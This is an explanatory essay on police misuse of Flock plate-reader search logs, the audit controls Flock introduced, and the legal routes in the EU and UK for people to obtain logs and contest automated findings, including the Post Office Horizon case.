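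### Officers who tracked people they knew

Marci Bakely, of Jefferson, Georgia, couldn't understand how her former boyfriend, then the police chief of nearby Braselton, always knew where she was. She put up cameras at home and had a mechanic check her car for trackers. In July 2024 he texted her that he had used a Flock camera, but claimed to have looked only once.

Months later she heard about Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes search logs obtained through public records requests. The logs showed that the chief had searched for her car hundreds of times over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Including searches for her daughter's car, the total was roughly 600. In August 2025 a judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators then took up the case and arrested the chief in November, but he died before trial.

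The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of, or charged with, misusing plate readers. In 26 of these cases, the alleged targets were current or former partners, former partners' new partners, or women the officer wanted to meet. Of the 50 cases, 46 involved Flock's system.

The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is larger, with 279 incidents involving automated license plate readers (ALPRs) by early December. Only some of the incidents involve stalking. Others include police stops caused by misread plates, data shared against policy, and officers who looked up their own cars. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras.

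The entries are more useful for learning how misuse was discovered. Most don't include this, but five of those in the table below do. The explanations for Milwaukee and Braselton come from press reports. Several entries are based on allegations that no court has yet ruled on.

| Place | Reported searches | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Niceville, Florida | 192 | Internal audit |
| Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Reporters noticed a pattern in the log |
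| Sarasota, Florida | Hundreds | A reporter's question |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands over several years | A reporter's question |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 in two months | A victim looked up her plate online |
| Oklahoma City, Oklahoma | Unspecified number over several months | A complaint from the public |
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 over 13 months | The officer told the victim |

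Across the whole database, at least 12 people came under suspicion because of an audit, and at least seven because of a journalist's inquiry or records request. Many of the audits date from the summer of 2026, when heavy press coverage had already given police forces more reason to check their searches. Thirteen states require forces to audit plate searches, according to New York University's Policing Project. In other states, the police chief often decides whether to audit them.

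These cases had usually gone on for months before they were discovered. In Katy, Texas, an officer allegedly searched for a former partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months. In Haines City, Florida, the searches for an officer's estranged wife went on for 22 months. The delay came from people not reading the log, which recorded the first search on the day it happened. In principle, someone could have caught the pattern within a week or two.

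In some places, even a careful reader would have learned little from the logs. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which made up nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and nobody noticed. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that fewer than 3 percent of searches there were linked to a criminal case. The Milwaukee officer in the table gave his reason as "investigation" every time, according to charging documents described in IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*.

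Counting searches can reveal misuse even when the user gives a false reason, because few genuine investigations require looking up the same plate 600 times. But the count identifies the right person only if users search under their own logins. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer who had allegedly searched for his former wife more than 1,000 times under a colleague's login.

Counts of misuse also depend on who does the counting, because police leaders and investigators have themselves come under suspicion. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and his deputy both resigned over allegations that they had tracked the chief's former wife. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective investigating a colleague for misusing Flock was himself suspected of misusing it.

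### Why known cases don't give a rate

Flock and its investors treat the known cases as reassuring. David Ulevitch, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the Post that the 40 or so Flock cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that the arrests show that the logs work, because nobody would have caught these officers without the logs.

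Langley has a point about the individual cases, since the logs gave Bakely, for one, evidence that was not available any other way. But we can infer little about the total number of offenders from the number of officers caught. The total is the number of known offenders divided by the share who get caught. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the cameras, points out that nobody knows whether Flock's tools catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. The Post's 46 Flock cases would mean about 48 offenders at the higher rate and 920 at the lower one. Among 140,000 users, that is one in 2,900 or one in 150.

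Even this calculation is too simple, because the 46 cases accumulated over several years, while 140,000 is the number of users at one time, and some of the accused may be innocent. d also varies from place to place. Georgia has a conspicuous number of entries in the institute's database, but it is also one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime, so its officers may be no worse than those elsewhere.

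The count also rises when people check searches more closely. An earlier copy of the Institute for Justice database, apparently from September 2026, listed 197 incidents, compared with 279 in December. Much of that increase probably came from police forces checking old searches after the Post's report, so it doesn't show that misuse increased.

To estimate a rate, an auditor would have to compare each search in a random sample, including ones that look ordinary, with a case file. This would be slow but not especially difficult if the searches had case numbers, but very few in Joplin did.

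### Less detail in the logs

In December 2025 Flock removed several of the most useful fields from the Network Audit. van Pelt's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025), a post on the Have I Been Flocked website, quotes an email from a Flock vice president telling customers that these logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they had searched for, vehicle descriptions or free-text reasons. The vice president wrote that the change would protect active investigations and keep officers safe. In a reply to a records request, also quoted in the post, police said that Flock, rather than the force, made the update on 11 December.

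The post accuses Flock of expunging a record the company had promised to keep permanently. In June 2025, Langley wrote that every search and its reason would remain in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered. But "expunged" is too strong if the searching agency still has the details. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* says the Organization Audit contains officers' names and plates.

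The loss is still serious. Suppose an officer in Ohio searches for his former wife's car every night after she moves to Texas. Her local police can no longer see that the same officer keeps searching their cameras for the same plate. Only his own force can, and it may not be checking. The Milwaukee case came to light because a victim looked up their plate online, but victims who do that will now find less.

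There is a good argument for hiding plates from the public. Many log entries link a plate to a word such as "homicide" or "drug trafficking", which could ruin the reputation of a driver who has done nothing wrong. A lawyer at EFF told 404 Media that the group doesn't publish such data because it could expose people whom the police have searched for. These risks are a reason to redact public copies of the logs, but not to withhold the details from the police force whose cameras the outsider searched.

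Flock also changed the reason field. In June 2025 it introduced a tool to block searches for reasons that a state prohibits, such as abortion. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that the tool accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the free-text field with a menu of preset reasons.

Preset reasons make a log easier to sort and prevent entries like "la la la la", but they also remove the kind of evidence EFF relied on. An officer who would once have typed "protest" or an ethnic slur now picks an offense from a list, and the search looks like any other. When EFF asked police in Irvine, California, about searches labeled "roma", a representative suggested that officers could use a case number or a different term. An auditor could check the search against a case number, but a different term would only make the search harder to find.

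### The controls of August 2026

On 13 August 2026, about a week after the Post's report, Flock announced new controls. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, lists the main ones:

- Every police search will need a case code by the end of the year. Officers can skip it in an emergency, but an administrator will then have to review the search.
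- By the same date, every force must use Audit Assistance, software that looks for abnormal searches and reports them to an administrator.
- Flock will suspend a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them.
- Cities will be able to share their cameras for some offenses and not others, for example for violent crime but not immigration enforcement.
- The default retention period falls from 30 days to seven, with an option to preserve data for cases that take longer.

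Flock had already offered case codes and Audit Assistance as options. Langley told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, 2026) that the company hadn't required them sooner because it expected local officials to do so, but only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers were using Audit Assistance. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project welcomed the change, but saw no reason why Flock hadn't required case numbers from the start and thought the law should require them. Langley said all 100 police chiefs he had spoken to supported the changes.

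The case code is probably the most valuable of these controls, because an auditor can compare it with the case file. The ACLU doubts that it will work any better than the reason field did. The code helps only if someone makes the comparison, and the Institute for Justice says that Norfolk has too few people responsible for audits to review the records effectively.

Audit Assistance could reduce that workload by searching for patterns such as repeated queries for one plate or bursts of activity at night. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three former deputies. A department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the software flagged them. These cases show that it catches some offenders, but not how many it misses. Flock keeps the criteria secret so that officers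 can't evade them, and no independent evaluator has tested the tool. An evaluator could do so without publishing the criteria, by planting fake stalking patterns in a log and counting how many the software finds.

Automatic suspension would fix the delay in stopping misuse seen in the known cases. If the software had locked out the officer in Katy after 20 searches, it would have prevented more than 1,900 others. But in some towns, the administrator who reviews suspicious searches is the police chief. Langley hopes mayors and city managers will press for regular audits or bring in outside police to supervise. A simpler solution would be to send every alert about a chief to someone outside the department.

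The shorter retention period will offer less protection against stalkers than it seems to, because someone who checks a plate every day needs only the last day's data. It does protect people from searches far into their past, but Flock's existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them.

Critics have proposed a stricter control that would require a warrant for each search, so that a judge would see the reason beforehand instead of an auditor seeing it afterwards, if ever. Flock says it is neither able to impose this requirement nor responsible for doing so. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises forces and vendors, objects that police usually need plate information quickly, and that waiting for a judge could delay their response to an active threat. This objection is strong in a kidnapping but much weaker for a search of where a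 car was three weeks ago, so a rule could require warrants for old data and exempt emergencies.

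## Who is allowed to see the logs?

Marci Bakely could show how often a police chief had searched for her car only because other people had obtained and published the logs. Outsiders can obtain logs in several ways, which differ in who can use them and which parts of the log they reveal.

| Route | Who may ask | What they receive | How long it takes | Usual grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
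| Data request under EU law | The person the data describe | Their own data, and an explanation of some automated decisions | One month, or three for complex requests | Other people's rights, including trade secrets |
| Public records request | Usually anyone | Existing records, often redacted | 20 working days in Britain; varies by US state | Harm to investigations, privacy, or no such record |
| Disclosure in a criminal case | The defendant | Material that could weaken the prosecution's case or help the defense | Before trial, often months after the arrest | Irrelevance, or a judge's ruling that the public interest requires secrecy |
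| Inspection | A regulator or official auditor | Potentially everything, including other people's data | No general deadline | Few, but the inspector may lack staff or jurisdiction |
| Vendor contract | The operator | Whatever the contract and software provide | At once, if the software has a report page | The contract doesn't promise it |

The first route is of little use to people who never learn that the system flagged them, because they have no reason to ask.

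### What a flagged person can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers shops, platforms and most of what welfare agencies do. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organization whether it is processing their personal data and get a copy of that data. They can also find out who else has received it, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case against the Austrian postal service, according to Agence Europe.

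The right of access to personal data covers part of the access log. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank, Pankki S, and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. He was entitled to learn when and why they had done so, but could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the colleagues' interests were taken into account. The ruling concerned employees following their employer's instructions. An employee who looks up a former partner is acting outside those instructions, so a stalking victim should have a stronger claim to the name.

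Because a copy of the data doesn't explain a decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where software alone makes a decision with serious effects. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the mathematical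 formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation.

The EU court instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Sending her a formula would not be an intelligible explanation, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from giving one. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a welfare agency could tell a claimant that its fraud model would not have flagged her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

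Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the material, but shouldn't be refused all of it.

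This is an improvement, because the company no longer decides whether its own claim of secrecy is justified. But the ruling doesn't specify at what stage the company must submit the material, and regulators may not welcome the extra work. The process is also slow. The EU court ruled more than five years after CK's first victory, and the Vienna court still had to decide what she would receive.

### When the police hold the data

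Police databases come under the Law Enforcement Directive instead. The directive also gives people a right of access, but member states can restrict it to avoid obstructing an investigation, to protect public or national security, or to protect other people. The police may also withhold the reason for a refusal if giving it would reveal the information they are protecting.

Under Article 17, the person can then ask the data protection regulator to check the police records on their behalf, which is known as indirect access. Article 25 requires the police to give the regulator the logs on request, but the regulator only has to tell the person that it has carried out the necessary checks and that they may go to court.

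Someone who gets this reply can't tell whether the police hold no data on them, hold accurate data, or held false data that the regulator has made them correct. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian case that the person can challenge the regulator's reply, and that the reviewing court must be able to examine the evidence behind it, which the person can't see. The person still has to decide whether to sue without knowing whether they have grounds.

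Regulators can get much more information than individuals can. Under the GDPR, they can obtain all the personal data and other information they need, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. Local oversight bodies are often weaker. In March 2026, the Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, California, which reviews police technology, received the city's proposed master contract with Flock less than 27 hours before the meeting scheduled to discuss it.

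### What the contract gives the operator

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) shows that a contract may do little to secure access to logs. Flock's terms say that customer data belong to the city, but they also let Flock upgrade the platform without the city's consent in any way it considers necessary to stay competitive. The board blames this kind of clause for search settings that Flock turned on elsewhere without telling its customers. A vendor with this freedom can also remove fields from the logs, as Flock did in 2025.

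Flock's published terms also allow the company itself to access or disclose data when it decides this is "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as legal process or fixing technical problems. If Flock breaks the contract, its liability is limited to the previous 12 months' fees, which the board puts at about $65,000 to $80,000 per program.

The board wanted Flock to get written consent before changing any feature that affects access, sharing or searches, and to pay penalties for unauthorized access. It also wanted police to audit the access logs at least monthly and report the results to the board. According to the board, unauthorized searches in Mountain View went unnoticed for over a year because nobody was reading the logs. It also asked the city to study a private "right to know" what Flock and similar vendors hold about a person, but conceded that this would be hard to combine with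 police work.

### What the public can find out

Anyone can make a public records request, which makes it the best route for journalists and researchers. But public records laws generally cover only records that already exist, so an agency that neglects to run audit reports, like Sedro-Woolley, which had never run one, can escape scrutiny as a result.

Some governments also publish AI registers, which are lists of the AI systems they use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Canada's federal register, which found that it made these systems visible without giving people a way to contest them. A Canadian can learn from the register that an agency uses a fraud model, but not that the model has flagged her.

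The same paper distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can invoke. A North Carolina document tells state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Federal agencies have had to list their AI systems since December 2020, and a 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people and a chance to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed both and kept appeals and human oversight, though an appeal is of limited use to someone who never learns that AI was involved.

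### How unequal access hurt the subpostmasters

Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches at the end of the 1990s. Horizon's errors worked much like false alerts from a surveillance system. If a branch held less cash than the software calculated, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted.

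Fujitsu, the company that built and ran Horizon, kept an archive of the transactions entered at each counter. An investigator could use these audit data to reconstruct a branch's accounts and look for where they went wrong. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A subpostmaster who saw only the shortfall would have had trouble explaining it, but the four identical entries make the cause fairly obvious.

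Subpostmasters couldn't search the archive. The Post Office could request extracts from Fujitsu, although its contract limited how many it could get each year without paying extra. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor, so the party seeking a conviction decided which records to obtain. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose problems with it.

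Even full access to the logs would not have solved every subpostmaster's case. The High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of these changes could look like the subpostmaster's own entries.

The law made matters worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. It replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which until 2000 made computer records inadmissible in a criminal trial unless the party using them showed that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission recommended repealing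 section 69 in 1997, a change the Post Office had wanted. One argument for repeal was that sound prosecutions could fail on a technicality.

*The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says that the threshold for rebutting this presumption is low, and that the prosecution must then prove the evidence reliable to the criminal standard. But a defendant needs some evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled most of it. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in *Computer Weekly*, points out that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could point to was the shortfall. Courts also often refused to order disclosure when computer evidence was in dispute, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

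The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than 50 should have made someone suspicious of the software. Parliament quashed the convictions collectively in May 2024.

People dispute how much of this was due to the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody cited the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. DIGIT reported that the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. The government is probably right that disclosure mattered more, but the two problems reinforced each other, because a prosecutor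 who doesn't have to prove that a system works has little reason to look for its faults.

### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January 2025 until that April. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would simply have brought back section 69. She replaced it in March with a scheme for challenging and testing computer evidence.

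The difficulty with section 69 is that nearly all evidence now passes through a computer, and prosecutors can't bring an expert to court for every text message. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, suggested matching the scrutiny to the technology in three tiers, from regulated devices that follow fixed rules, through semi-automated tools, to complex probabilistic systems. Facial recognition would presumably belong in the last tier, and the prosecution would have to show that it was reliable.

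Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of the Lords debate on 10 March, suggests that ministers preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, and keep the presumption that computers work correctly. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, called this a "quick fix" and asked how anyone could challenge a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it.

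In the same debate, Lord Beamish described the first appeal over Capture, the Post Office software that preceded Horizon. The Post Office had originally said it had no information about Capture, so campaigners pieced together how the software worked. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the appeal.

The bill became law on 8 May 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June record no discussion of a rule on computer evidence, and the amendments approved that day deal largely with other matters, such as sentencing hearings. The call for evidence had closed more than a year earlier and had produced few visible results.

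### A right to test the system

The subpostmasters knew what the software had found but had no way to check it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that this is a general problem, and that the law has concentrated on explaining automated decisions when people need evidence to challenge them. For example, someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still can't tell whether it was right.

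Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- The person doesn't know why the system decided against them.
- They have an explanation but can't check it.
- They have evidence but nowhere to take it.
- An appeal exists, but has no clear standards.
- They win, and nobody corrects the decision.

The proposed remedy for the second failure is a right to test the system. The person, or a representative, submits altered inputs and sees whether the result changes, without needing to see the model's code. Suppose a fraud model flags everyone who scores above 0.70, and a claimant scores 0.73. She reruns her case with a different postcode and gets 0.41. She now has evidence that her address, rather than anything she did, caused the flag. The man police stopped over a score of 63 could ask for a comparison with a sharper photograph of the wanted person. This would work only if the operator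 had kept the software version and watchlist from that day.

The EU court's suggestion in CK's case is similar, but it lets the company choose which changes to tell the person about, whereas Stewart's proposal lets the person choose. The company might leave out the embarrassing changes.

To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended.

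| Plaintiff's access to evidence | Cases ended | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) |

All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. An American law known as Section 230 protects these platforms from much liability for what their users post, and access to evidence doesn't help when the law doesn't recognize the claim.

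Stewart says the pattern in these figures almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so they don't show that access wins cases. When it was unclear how much access plaintiffs had, Stewart counted those who made specific, testable claims as having partial access and those who made general claims as having none, which also made well-prepared cases more likely to end up in the access group. The sample also includes regulators' published settlements and findings, which are successes by definition. The better argument for the proposal, which Stewart also makes, is that fairness requires letting people check the evidence against them.

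A fraudster could use the same right to learn how to avoid detection. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas. Limiting the number of tests would help too.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy about logs is justified. If anyone could ask whether police had searched for their car, a drug dealer could ask regularly to find out whether he was being investigated. Publishing officers' names could expose them to reprisals. Logs also contain information about third parties, who may be in more danger than anyone else. Suppose a woman flees her violent husband in a car registered in his name, and a friend reports her missing. If the registered owner is entitled to see every search for the car, he learns where and when the police were looking for her.

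But these reasons apply to particular entries, and often only for a time. Once a case has closed, revealing that police searched for a car will usually do little harm. An agency can release the rest of the log immediately and the sensitive entries later. It can also replace each officer's name with a random code that stays the same from one search to the next, and it would need to do the same for license plates. The public could then see that one user had searched for the same car 600 times, without learning who it was.

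If even a redacted copy is too risky to share, a judge or inspector can review the log in private. The EU's trade secrets directive offers a model for court cases. It lets a judge restrict access to sensitive documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers, and then publish a redacted judgment. Police intelligence may be too sensitive to show the other side at all, in which case only the inspector can review it.

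An inspector can see the whole log but doesn't know the people in it. A police chief's searches for Bakely's car might look like police work to an inspector, but Bakely would have recognized the chief as her former boyfriend. A person who makes an indirect request could therefore give the inspector the names of anyone they fear. The inspector would check whether those people had searched for the requester or the requester's car without a genuine case. The inspector would reveal only those searches, so a suspect who made the same request would learn nothing about a real investigation.

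## What rights does a person have to contest an automated finding?

Evidence of a mistake is useful only if someone has a duty to look at it and the power to correct the mistake. Suppose someone steals a woman's car in March. The police find and return it two weeks later, but nobody removes the plate from the watchlist of stolen cars. In June a camera in another town reads the plate correctly. An officer compares the photograph with the list and confirms the match, and armed police stop her on her way to work. They let her go after 40 minutes, but her plate stays on the list, which several other forces have copied.

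### What a usable challenge needs

To drive to work tomorrow without another stop, she has to get through eight steps.

| Step | What the driver needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An officer tells her that a camera alert led to the stop | She thinks it was a random check and doesn't complain |
| Reasons | The police explain that her plate is on a list of stolen cars | She argues that the camera misread her plate, which it didn't |
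| Standing | The rules let her complain about a list that another force compiled | Each force sends her to the other |
| Evidence | She can get the list entry and the record of the car's return | It is her word against the database |
| Independent reviewer | Someone who had no part in the stop can overrule it | The officer who confirmed the match confirms it again |
| Deadline | An answer within, say, two weeks | The police stop her again while she waits |
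| Remedy | The police delete the entry and compensate her | She wins the argument and stays on the list |
| Correction of every copy | All the forces that copied the entry delete it too | Cameras in the next town flag her |

A person must get through all eight steps to have the error corrected everywhere. If each step works for 80 percent of the people who reach it, only about 17 percent (0.8⁸) will succeed. If nobody tells people about the alerts, none will succeed, however good the appeal procedure is.

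*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, on states that used algorithms to make decisions about people. Some states didn't notify the people affected, some explained the decision badly, and some gave too little information about how to appeal. Those people could sue, but many lacked the money, the time or the knowledge of their rights.

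### When does a score count as a decision?

The best-known right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22 of the GDPR. The article forbids organizations from making a decision solely by automated processing if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

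When an organization bases an automated decision on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorizes, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures". The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has held that these measures must include the same three rights.

In 2023 the CJEU decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The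 data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court.

The CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A probability can be a decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so calculating the score was itself the decision.

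The court was worried that OQ couldn't have obtained an explanation of the logic behind the decision if only the bank had made one. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it to her. The bank would have had that duty but couldn't have fulfilled it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

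The CJEU's ruling on credit scores makes it harder for a vendor to avoid responsibility by saying that its customers make the decisions. Suppose a company scores benefit claimants for fraud and a welfare office stops payments in 97 of every 100 cases it flags. The score would seem to count as a decision, even though an official signs each letter. If the office stopped payments in only 40 of 100 cases, the score probably wouldn't count, and at 70 the answer is unclear. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A claimant would need similar evidence about the welfare office, and the office's logs would be the best source.

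The ruling's effect is less clear when an operator runs its own software and has an employee click "confirm". The CJEU stressed that OQ's case involved three parties, which created the gap. An operator that has both the model and the final say can explain the decision itself. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a token human gesture doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, though someone still has to prove that the click was only a token gesture.

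The European Commission has proposed weakening the article in a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a compromise draft that the member states discussed leaves the change out.

### An explanation without an appeal

Article 86 of the AI Act better covers decisions that a human approves with a click, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The text in compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *EU AI Act* applies to any decision that an operator bases on a high-risk system's output, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements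 of the decision.

That is only one of the eight steps. The article doesn't require the operator to reconsider anything, so the person has to seek review under another law. EU or national law can also create exceptions.

The article applies to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure. The list includes remote biometric identification, so a man arrested after a facial recognition match should be able to get an explanation. A driver flagged by a check of license plates against a list of stolen cars probably wouldn't get one, because plates are not biometric data and the check doesn't clearly fit any of the other categories.

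It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the amendments that delayed the Act's logging duties did not move its general starting date of August 2026. The amended *Article 113* delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. Someone who asks for an explanation today can argue that Article 86 is in force, and the operator can answer that no system is legally high-risk until next December.

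### The procedure for platform workers

Suppose the driver works for a ride-hailing company. Because of the police stop, she misses three trips, and the company's software flags her as unreliable and suspends her account. She now has much better rights, at least on paper, under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps. The EU has about 43 million such workers, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

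The directive, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The rights to an explanation and a review cover every significant decision that an automated system makes or supports, so the company can't avoid them by having an employee approve the suspension. The table compares the directive with what the GDPR offers someone contesting an automated decision.

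| Step | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organization must disclose that it makes such decisions | Written information about the systems by the first working day, and before changes that affect working conditions |
| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | Written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and a contact person to discuss them |
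| Standing | The person concerned, who may appoint a nonprofit body to act for them | The worker or a representative |
| Evidence | A copy of the person's own data | A court can also order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential material |
| Reviewer | A human at the organization, then a regulator or court | The platform, then impartial dispute resolution |
| Deadline | One month, or three for complex requests | Two weeks |
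| Remedy | Correction of wrong data, and compensation for damage | Correction of the decision, or compensation if that is impossible |
| Every copy | The organization must tell recipients about corrections, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | No additional rule |

The directive also prohibits platforms from punishing workers who complain. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and employers may not discipline or dismiss staff for doing so. Without this protection, an employee who overruled the software too often might seem bad at the job.

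The weakest point of the review process is that the platform conducts the first review of its own decision. The deadlines are also odd, because the platform must reply within two weeks of a worker's request but must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of adopting it. If "the decision" means the original one, a driver who requests a review on day 10 can receive a timely reply on day 24, ten days after the correction deadline.

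Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that all but four had missed it. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having implemented the directive. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries tagged in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

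The delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. A suspended driver in Milan can use the new procedure, but one in Paris, where the government was still drafting its law, has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. French courts must interpret that national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### The driver against the police

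None of this helps her with the stop itself, because the weaker Law Enforcement Directive covers police work on crime. Its Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorizes them and provides safeguards. The only safeguard the article specifies is human intervention. A right to challenge the decision is in the preamble but not in the article.

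She would first have to show that the alert was a decision. The police will say it was only a tip, and that an officer decided to stop the car. She could borrow the reasoning in SCHUFA and argue that officers stop almost every car the system flags. But SCHUFA concerned a different law, and a court might see an alert as more like a phone call from a witness than a credit score. She would also have to show that the stop affected her significantly. Forty minutes with armed police should be enough, but a two-minute check of her papers might not be.

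The officer's click probably defeats her argument. The officer did compare the photograph with the list, so the decision was not solely automated. But this check could not have found the mistake, because the plate really was on the list. To find it, the officer would have had to look up whether the car was still missing. A rule based only on whether a human took part does not account for what that person was able to check.

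Her best right is under Article 16 of the same directive, which entitles people to have the police correct inaccurate data about them, whether or not anybody has made an automated decision. The force that corrects the data must tell the authority that supplied them and everyone it has passed them to, and those recipients must correct their copies. This covers the last of the eight steps in the table, which most appeal procedures neglect. However, she has to know about the entry first, and the police don't always have to tell her.

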